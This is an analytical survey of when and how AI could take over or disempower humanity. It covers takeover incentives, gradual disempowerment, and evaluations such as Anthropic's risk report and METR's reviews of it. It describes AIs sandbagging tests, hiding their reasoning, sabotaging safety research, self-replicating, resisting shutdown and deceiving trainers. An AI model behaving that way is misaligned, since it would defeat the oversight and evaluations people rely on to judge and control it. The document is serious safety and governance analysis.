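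The inequality makes an AI's timing depend on how fast its odds of success grow. If the odds double every month, as in the earlier example, an AI with a threshold of 25 percent becomes willing to act about six months before one with a threshold of 95 percent. If they double every year, the gap is nearly six years, in which people might catch the less patient AIs and learn from them. If MIRI's argument is right, the period in which takeover is possible but risky will be shorter, so people will get less safety from an AI's fear of failure, but the argument does not show that the period will be too short to be useful.

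MIRI also holds that an AI's good behaviour while it is weak does not indicate how it would behave with a real chance of taking over. The inequality partly supports this, since an AI that values its peaceful alternative at 0.9 would behave well until its chance of success exceeded 95 percent, and then rebel.

### Giving an AI something to lose

People may be able to dissuade an AI from attempting a takeover by offering it a better peaceful alternative. A misaligned AI has little to lose at present, since its developers would probably retrain it or shut it down if they discovered its aims. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money largely as they like. However, the payment needed could be absurdly large. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally and had a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would want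 more than half the universe in return for not trying.

The proposal is therefore to train AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. In the paper's example, an AI's utility from *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

Even unlimited wealth is worth no more than 1 to this AI, so a 50 percent chance of ruling the universe is worth 0.5. If it puts a 51 percent chance on people keeping their promise to pay, they need to offer about $394:

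0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5

Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. The sum is tiny because the AI is extremely cautious, and developers would have to succeed in training it that way. The method also stops working when an AI is more confident of winning than of getting paid, so it works best for an AI that could take over but is far from certain to succeed.

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic about superintelligence. His *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) models an AI that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. The AI trades for the zinc if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, it limits what it takes so that they stay. If they can do neither, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing. Even an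 AI with no long-term stake in humanity might pay in advance, because people could otherwise refuse to produce more than they need to survive. In the model, the worst outcome requires both an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

These are mostly reasons for an AI not to ruin people, and it could still rule them. In the third case, Thompson compares the AI to a rational autocrat, and people permanently under one would be disempowered even if it fed them well. The argument also assumes that human labour has some value to the AI. Once machines reached what Cotra calls supremacy in producing everything the AI wanted, people could no longer bargain by threatening to stop work.

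### Why the definitions leave motive out

Most definitions of the milestone, with the partial exception of prepotence, depend on whether an attempt to disempower humanity would succeed, regardless of how likely an attempt is. One reason is that researchers can measure some of an AI's abilities but cannot reliably check its aims, which a company can also change by retraining the model without making it less capable. Another is that the milestone is meant to warn people when their safety starts to depend on what AI systems want, a condition Carlsmith calls "vulnerability to motivations". If the definition also required a hostile motive, the milestone would come too late to serve as a warning, or would never come.

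A milestone based only on capability does not distinguish between AIs with different motives. Two AIs with a 30 percent chance of success count equally as takeover-capable, though one might attempt a takeover tomorrow and the other might wait until it was almost sure to win. Work that makes AI less willing to try, such as training it to hate deception, also leaves the milestone's date unchanged. Forecasters could report a second date, when an AI first exists that would both try and have a substantial chance of success. That date would be closer to what most people want to know, but it would rest on guesses about the aims of systems nobody has built.

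### Takeover on a person's orders

The motive could also come from a person, such as a chief executive or head of state who orders an obedient AI to seize power for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover and mechanisms that concentrate power as separate challenges. The same AI could create both, and the inequality applies to both, with the person's values replacing the AI's in the second case.

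Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and its peaceful alternative at 0.9. If slight inhibitions add 0.05 to the bar, it would not act for itself below a 95 percent chance of success. Its owner has the same inhibitions but values the present at only 0.3, so if the AI obeys, the attempt comes at 35 percent. Fear of prison might raise the owner's threshold, to 67.5 percent if failure is worth −1 to them. But if any of a hundred people could give the order, the attempt comes at the lowest of their thresholds.

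An AI's inhibitions still matter when a person directs it, provided it can refuse orders. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and an AI that refused to help would protect the public much as a disobedient army does. But an owner who controls the AI's training might be able to remove those inhibitions, which is harder to do with an army. Making an AI more loyal to its owner therefore reduces the danger from the AI's ambitions but increases the danger from the owner's, unless that loyalty has limits. Carlsmith's account of "rogue" behaviour does not cover an owner who uses an AI to seize power, because it concerns power that an AI seeks in ways its makers did not intend.

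Whether such a coup belongs in a forecast depends on the definition. Greenblatt's definitions include people who use AI to seize power, while the commenter's proposed definition excludes them because it requires the AI itself to end up in power. If one person permanently ruled the world with an AI's help, a human would still control the future, but humanity as a whole would not.

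## Disempowerment without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any AI or would-be dictator trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI instead of people. Companies would make these decisions to save money, governments to keep up with other governments, and individuals because an AI was more patient than their friends. This would not require sudden leaps in AI capabilities, or AI systems that coordinate or seek power.

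*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. They might still be numerous and rich.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they damage themselves if they neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a world without it.

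In the economy, this dependence works through wages. Labour has received about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn mainly by doing work that companies need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do the complex tasks too, most people will lose their income and their say in what the economy produces. Companies that insist on human decision-makers will lose business to companies that don't. People may get little warning from wages, which in the paper's simplified model rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

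States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government is considering abolishing elections and expects a general strike in response. If human labour produces 60 percent of its revenue, the strike could ruin it. If AI produces nearly all of it and human labour only 3 percent, the government can ignore the strike. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-funded states, which rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated army might not do. Elections might well continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

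Culture has depended on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that destroyed its followers eventually had no one left to spread it, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, distribute and respond to most of what circulates, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, accepts this point.

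Disempowerment might begin before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could gradually stop serving what people want, even while people are still nominally doing it.

The economy, the state and culture may fail to correct one another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to its citizens, but the citizens would then depend more on a state that no longer depended on them and was becoming less reliable. Companies can also use their wealth to change policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

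Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live well but have little influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than ever, yet remain marginal within modern states. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. A forecaster could easily miss relative disempowerment, because the economy would be growing quickly and most people might be better off than before.

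### Could people keep their influence?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most damaging objection to the economic argument, which is that people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the humans who own capital. Competition gives these owners a reason to let AI manage their investments unsupervised, but not to give those investments away. And if AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it.

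The critic therefore expects a few people to gain most of the power, rather than humans to lose it altogether. A few dozen people lead the American and Chinese governments and the top AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, these leaders could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser where current policy would lead, and they would have every reason to change course. The critic guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

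This is a good reply to the claim that every human would lose power. But permanent rule by a few hundred owners and officials would still be disempowerment, just as permanent rule by one person would. The critic grants that the paper describes a new way for this to happen without the elite having to plan a coup.

Defenders of the paper also doubt that ownership would protect the elite. Property rights protect owners only as long as the state is willing to enforce them, and people who lose their savings when nobody needs their labour cannot earn them back. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though the king has long had no real say in how the government spends the money. AI systems that serve an institution might similarly come to act in the name of its human head without giving that person any real say.

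The British example is weaker than it looks, because kings lost power through violence and the threat of it. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and later kings gave up powers knowing what had happened to him. A closer parallel would be AI systems overthrowing a few governments and the other governments surrendering, which would be a takeover.

The critic also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, with better evidence and better AI to help them. The time they have depends on the speed of the drift. Suppose organisations that no person really controls own 1 percent of the world's wealth and grow by 12 percent a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 8 percent. The uncontrolled organisations would own as much as everyone else after about 126 years. If the rates were 30 and 10 percent, this would take only about 28 years.

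Time helps only if people can still act. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, gives a largely political answer to gradual disempowerment, which is that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting has been effective partly because governments needed the voters, so it may not protect people once governments no longer need them.

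Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper treats people as passive. The feedback loops it describes all make matters worse, whereas real societies resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies.

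These are good reasons to expect a more violent and uneven process than the paper describes, but weaker reasons to expect people to win. The machine-breakers failed to stop mechanization, and a strike works only while employers need the strikers. A country that held back on AI could also fall behind one that did not. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when AI has done the least damage and the fewest people see a reason to resist.

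### An outcome nobody chose

Andrew Critch described a related danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone who gets distracted catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front.

His main example is the "production web". Companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that automate the most can trade the fastest. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they are self-sufficient as a group. People get cheap goods and generous redundancy payments, so few of them complain. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, people depend on them and can't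 shut them down. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version AI replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and the others have to follow or fall behind. The result is the same each time because competition keeps pushing towards automation. Shutting down one company, or making its AI safe, would only leave room for a competitor.

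One objection is that an automated company with well-aligned AI could trade just as fast without destroying the air its shareholders breathe, so the story would end differently if every company's AI served its shareholders. Critch answers that companies will deploy AI as soon as it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over their rivals, without waiting until it is reliable enough to keep humanity safe. On this account, competition is dangerous largely because it leads companies to accept imperfect alignment, so better alignment methods and weaker competition would both help.

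Critch and Russell use the production web to illustrate "diffusion of responsibility", the first of six types in their classification. They sort harms by asking whether one group was mainly responsible for the AI and, if so, whether that group expected a large effect, expected harm, intended harm, or was acting for a state. The first question matters most for whether people can reverse the harm. When a single company is responsible, a court or government knows whom to order to stop. In the production web, the court or government would have to stop thousands of companies at once, all profitable and many essential.

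Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees as their only source of food. This happens without any plan on the tree's part, and people could similarly become unable to do without AI that never tried to control them. Unlike the ants, though, people can see the dependence coming and put resources into keeping alternatives.

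### The point of no return

If control can disappear in this way, the date of a takeover may be the wrong date to forecast. Kokotajlo proposed instead forecasting the point of no return, when people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk. He was thinking partly of career advice. Someone who needs ten years of training to be useful should choose another plan if the point of no return is eight years away, even if a takeover is twenty years away.

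His third example, after the confined superhuman system and the persuasion tools, is the closest to gradual disempowerment. No AI can take over yet, but weak, narrow systems have spread through the economy and started to speed up growth. Their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe, but they earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. Safety researchers wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition.

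Some readers objected that people lose influence gradually over years, whereas a takeover happens on a particular day. How much influence people have left depends on what they could still do, which is a matter of judgement. One critic remarked that people had already lost some influence by 1960, because Norbert Wiener did not give up his other work to focus on alignment.

Kokotajlo partly concedes this. He accepts in his essay that control might fade over several years, and that the loss might have begun long ago. He later explained that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone. He also offered to call the single date a toy model.

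The shape of the decline in people's influence determines how misleading a single date is. The table gives three invented cases in which people lose half their present influence by the same date.

| How influence declines | Half gone | Three-quarters gone | Nine-tenths gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, after a new model's release in year 5 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| By a tenth of today's level every year | 5 years | 7.5 years | 9 years |
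| By half every five years | 5 years | 10 years | 17 years |

In the first case, a planner needs only one date. In the last, forecasters who agree about every fact could give dates twelve years apart if they define "most" differently. The production web and gradual disempowerment look more like the last case, so a forecast of either would be more useful as a curve than as a date.

### Degrees of lost control

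Official definitions of "loss of control" vary a great deal in how bad and how lasting the loss has to be. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rated each scenario for severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then proposed three degrees:

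- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The coding agent that wiped a company's database is an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

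They count only the last two as loss of control. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Their scale is logarithmic and sets extinction at $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, and extinction scores 100.

Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report because they consider it too uncertain for their method. The method is also poorly suited to it because they had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence in every scenario. Relative disempowerment would be permanent, but it might do no economic damage, in which case it would score low on both axes.

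They acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can tell when control was lost and the damage appears only later. Their three degrees describe how bad an outcome is, which doesn't help people recognise such a problem as it develops.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to keep. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, leaving aside goals that would come about anyway. Control in this sense requires four things:

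- People can choose goals and change them later.
- They can observe what is happening, decide what to do and act on it.
- They have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system they rely on are working towards compatible goals.

Control also exists at several levels. A person, a company or humanity as a whole can lose it without the others losing it. The owner of the wiped database lost control of something that mattered to the company, but humanity did not lose control. Stix and colleagues would not count the event as a loss of control at all.

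On this definition, AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control without gaining control itself. If fake evidence written by AI floods the courts, for example, judges may no longer be able to establish the facts, even though no AI has taken charge of the courts. Conversely, people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without controlling every AI system.

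The definition is too broad to serve as a milestone, since Chin and colleagues accept that losses of this kind have long been possible. It is more useful for deciding when delegation becomes dangerous. The critic of gradual disempowerment argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because AI would make better decisions. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, this could be true only while people can still change the goals. A city that lets AI run its buses has given up very little if it can vote for different routes next year, but if it cannot, good service does not mean that its people are in control.

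### Why the capability milestone is not enough

AI could disempower people without being capable of a takeover. People could lose their influence to many separate AI systems that serve different companies and never act together, none of which could defeat the rest of the world. AI would probably still reach the milestone during this process, since AI that runs factories, police forces and armies has most of the access a takeover would require. But by then people might already be unable to regain their influence.

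Takeover capability is not sufficient for disempowerment either, since an AI that has it, like the obedient planner, might never use it. Humanity might live alongside such AI for decades and keep its elections, property and ability to change course.

A forecaster concerned with disempowerment in general therefore needs to measure people's influence as well as AI's abilities. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. None of these measures has a known danger level, and a rise in AI's share of output might mean only that people are getting richer. It would be more worrying if people also became less able to reverse the change, for example because no government could manage without AI in its hospitals or tax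 offices. That could happen even if every AI system had failed every test of its ability to take over.

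## Judging whether current systems fall short

To show that its model could not disempower humanity, a developer usually makes an argument from inability. It lists abilities that a takeover would require, tests the model for them, and concludes that the model could not succeed because it lacks at least one. For instance, a model that cannot hide its actions for an hour could not spend a month secretly copying itself onto other companies' servers, however good it was at hacking.

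The argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to know the model's goals or how governments would respond to a rebellion. If every route to takeover requires all the abilities on the list, the chance that the model has all of them is no higher than the chance that it has the least likely one. Failing one good test can therefore be enough to show that the model falls short.

A second failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks the abilities for a takeover if both tests could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a takeover requires secrecy and hacking, and a model has a 50 percent chance of having each ability, independently of the other. Each ability has its own test, which misses it one time in five. If the misses are independent and the model fails both tests, the chance that it has both abilities falls from 25 percent to about 3 percent. But if the tests are accurate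 except for a one-in-five chance that the model hides its abilities in both, the chance falls only to 12.5 percent.

### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument of this kind. It covers the company's models up to 15 July, including "Model 2", which is only used internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. For example, a misaligned model might sabotage safety research, poison the data used to train later models, escape and operate on its own, or undermine decisions inside a major government.

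Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the abilities they would need to do such things unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions. Anthropic's other claims are mostly about the models' aims and the company's safeguards, but it accepts that many of these claims would fail if the first were false. It rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February.

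In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

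The review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. The conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors. A lack of ability protects people only until a model gains that ability, whereas good aims and strong safeguards might continue to protect them as models improve.

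### Running out of hard tests

A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the test is hard enough for the model to fail. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. METR concluded that these tasks could not put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. The results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for the same conclusion. The judgement was reasonable, but it was an expert's inference from a pattern of mistakes, which is weaker evidence than a clear failure on a test of that ability.

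Anthropic has the same difficulty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Reviewers have to rely more on indirect evidence, such as what a company's staff think and whether anything has gone wrong so far.

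Staff surveys have turned out to be weak evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low, citing in part a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the company. It agreed because its own later tests suggested that the model could not do such work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

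An absence of incidents also provides some evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) relied partly on the weeks in which people had used Opus 4.6 without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often, but poor evidence about a model that would act only if it had a real chance of success.

By November, METR was less sure that Anthropic's models fell short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found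 most informative, because it might help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### What the tests can miss

Even a hard test covers only what its designers thought of. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's claim that its list of threats is sufficient. He argues that if a company names eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each, this shows little about a ninth, because the company prepared for the eight it had named. Researchers disagree about which abilities would be enough for a takeover, so a model that lacks an ability on one company's list could still have another route to power.

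Abilities may also be more dangerous in combination. For example, one test might show that a model can break into poorly protected servers but cannot get enough computing power to run many copies of itself, and another might show that it can earn modest sums of money online. Neither result is alarming alone, but a model that could do both might pay for its own copies. Several models working together, or a model with a human accomplice, could fill one another's gaps in the same way. A company that tests one model on one task at a time would miss these combinations.

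Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is a more basic problem. A model can do it only if it recognises that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This makes its first claim, that the models are bad at hiding things, partly circular, because the evidence comes from tests and a model that was good at hiding things might hide that as well. Mowshowitz makes this point too, although he thinks the claim is probably true for now. Sandbagging is also difficult, because a model would have to fail convincingly across many different tests without once revealing this in its written reasoning.

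A test result applies only to the access the model had during the test, and the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 showed that testers can be wrong about that access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. After release, customers may also connect a model to systems the developer has never seen.

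### Nineteen studies and a verdict of "weakly plausible"

Academic researchers have also tried to judge how good the evidence is. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 experimental studies of eight properties that writers on AI risk consider important for loss of control. Three members of the team rated each study for three kinds of validity:

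- **Construct validity:** whether the experiment measures the property at all. A model that describes itself correctly may only be repeating its training data.
- **Content validity:** whether it covers the whole property or just part of it.
- **External validity:** whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

The raters marked each kind as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with any "insufficient" mark counted as speculative. Otherwise, the study's findings determined whether the property counted as plausible or implausible, "weakly" if most of the marks were doubtful and "highly" if most were reasonable. The team then combined the studies of each property.

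| Property | Meaning | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
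| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies of itself and keeping them running | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing about itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge | Weakly implausible |

Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, including several independent experiments in which models pretended to share their trainers' aims or schemed against instructions. But it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating patterns in an artificial setting. The two studies of autonomous replication contradicted each other. None of the 19 studies had high external validity.

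Uuk and colleagues summarise all this by calling loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the direction and quality of the evidence, so it doesn't mean "unlikely". If a flawed experiment finds that a model resists shutdown, the result is "weakly plausible" whether 2 percent or 90 percent of deployed models would resist. A better experiment could change the label to "highly plausible" even if the models stayed the same. Multiplying the eight judgements together also wouldn't give a probability of losing control. Uuk and colleagues don't combine them, because nobody has a tested account of how the properties work together or whether all eight would be enough for loss of control.

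For the same reason, the review gives little support to the claim that current models lack the relevant abilities. Weak evidence that models have an ability is not evidence that they lack it, and Uuk and colleagues stress that most of the low ratings reflect flaws in the experiments rather than negative findings. The exception is situational awareness, where the soundest study found evidence against the ability. Even that rating depends on how the evidence is scored, since stricter scoring would lower it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible".

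The review may also be out of date. It appeared in October 2026 but covers systems available up to mid-2025, before any of the models in METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic existed. That may partly explain why it fits poorly with Bengio and colleagues' report of models that can tell when they are being tested.

Some of the gaps may be permanent, because the most realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet and survive there is to let it try, and no responsible laboratory would do that. Uuk and colleagues therefore suspect that tests for the most dangerous properties cannot achieve high external validity. Their definition of loss of control requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, so it is much easier to meet than disempowerment. They also leave out cases in which people hand over decisions voluntarily. Better evidence about all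 eight properties would not show whether an AI with those properties could defeat everyone trying to stop it.

### Company thresholds

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company will manage the risks of more capable models, often by naming capability levels that require stronger safeguards. The frameworks of the three leading American developers focus on the parts of a possible takeover.

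The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower threshold for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One way to reach the higher threshold is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. The framework lists sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards as research topics but sets no thresholds for them.

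The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has thresholds for speeding up and automating AI research. Its threshold for "instrumental reasoning" relates more directly to control. A model crosses it when its situational awareness and ability to act stealthily are great enough that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

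Anthropic sets thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and reworded both thresholds before its August report. Anthropic addresses misalignment through the chain of claims that METR reviewed.

None of the three sets a threshold for takeover itself. A company can test how well its model does research or evades a monitor, but whether a takeover would succeed depends on rival AI systems, governments and power grids that the company neither controls nor fully understands. Even the levels for component abilities have little scientific basis. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. As with other ability milestones, a model could become dangerous before or after crossing one of these levels.

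The research thresholds are still useful as warnings, because a model that can do AI research might soon help produce the abilities it lacks. It is less clear how much they constrain a company. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin complains that the latest version of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

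In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies' claims about the risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce systems able to overpower humanity. METR published its two reviews of the August report about 14 and 16 weeks after Anthropic's assessment ended, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model.

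## Published estimates of when AI could disempower humanity

Many forecasters have published estimates of when AI could match people at office work or research, but very few have published estimates of when it could disempower humanity. Anyone who wants the second kind of estimate usually has to derive it from a forecast of something else.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has made one of the few direct estimates. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he forecasts when AI will be "powerful enough to take over the world were it misaligned" and also be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or 2029 to about 2126. He gives the milestone about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

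Ord bases this wide range on disagreement among experts. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord thinks it is unreasonable to be confident of a narrow range when well-informed people disagree this much.

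Ord's milestone arrives only once AI is able to take over and has also doubled the rate of progress. His median for takeover capability alone must therefore be 2038 or earlier. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord called the milestone "the deadline for alignment". He said he did not mean the stage at which AI is better than people at many things but there are too few chips to run many copies of it.

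The wording does not specify how likely a takeover must be to succeed or which defences the AI would face, so two people who agree with Ord about the pace of AI progress could still give different dates.

### Forecasts of nearby milestones

Greenblatt forecasts something close to takeover capability in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He applies Cotra's idea of parity to all the work of maintaining and improving AI, including mining and manufacturing, and to "winning wars (broadly construed)". Parity is reached when the people in charge would do better to dismiss every human than to go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt allows a short period for repurposing robots and factories, but no further progress in AI.

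Taken literally, the definition implies that if every AI system turned against people on the day this milestone arrived, leaving them with only the AI of 2020, the two sides would be about equally good at fighting and at supplying themselves. The milestone is therefore closest to a coordination advantage with roughly even odds. A takeover could become possible earlier if the AI systems took people by surprise, or later if they couldn't act together.

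Greenblatt's post also reports Cotra's medians for parity in AI research and in AI production. In Planned Obsolescence, she says she would not be "totally shocked" to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. Production supremacy, the last of her milestones, comes after production parity, so her median for it cannot be earlier than mid-2032.

The table also includes the forecasts of self-sufficient AI that Cotra and Lee gave in their debate.

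| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Other odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI able to take over that is also doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 80 percent between 2029 and about 2126 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and war | Late 2034 | – |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 | 30 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 | – |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | – |
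| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Within 10 years | – |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | In about 50 years | Under 10 percent within 20 years, 10 to 20 percent never |

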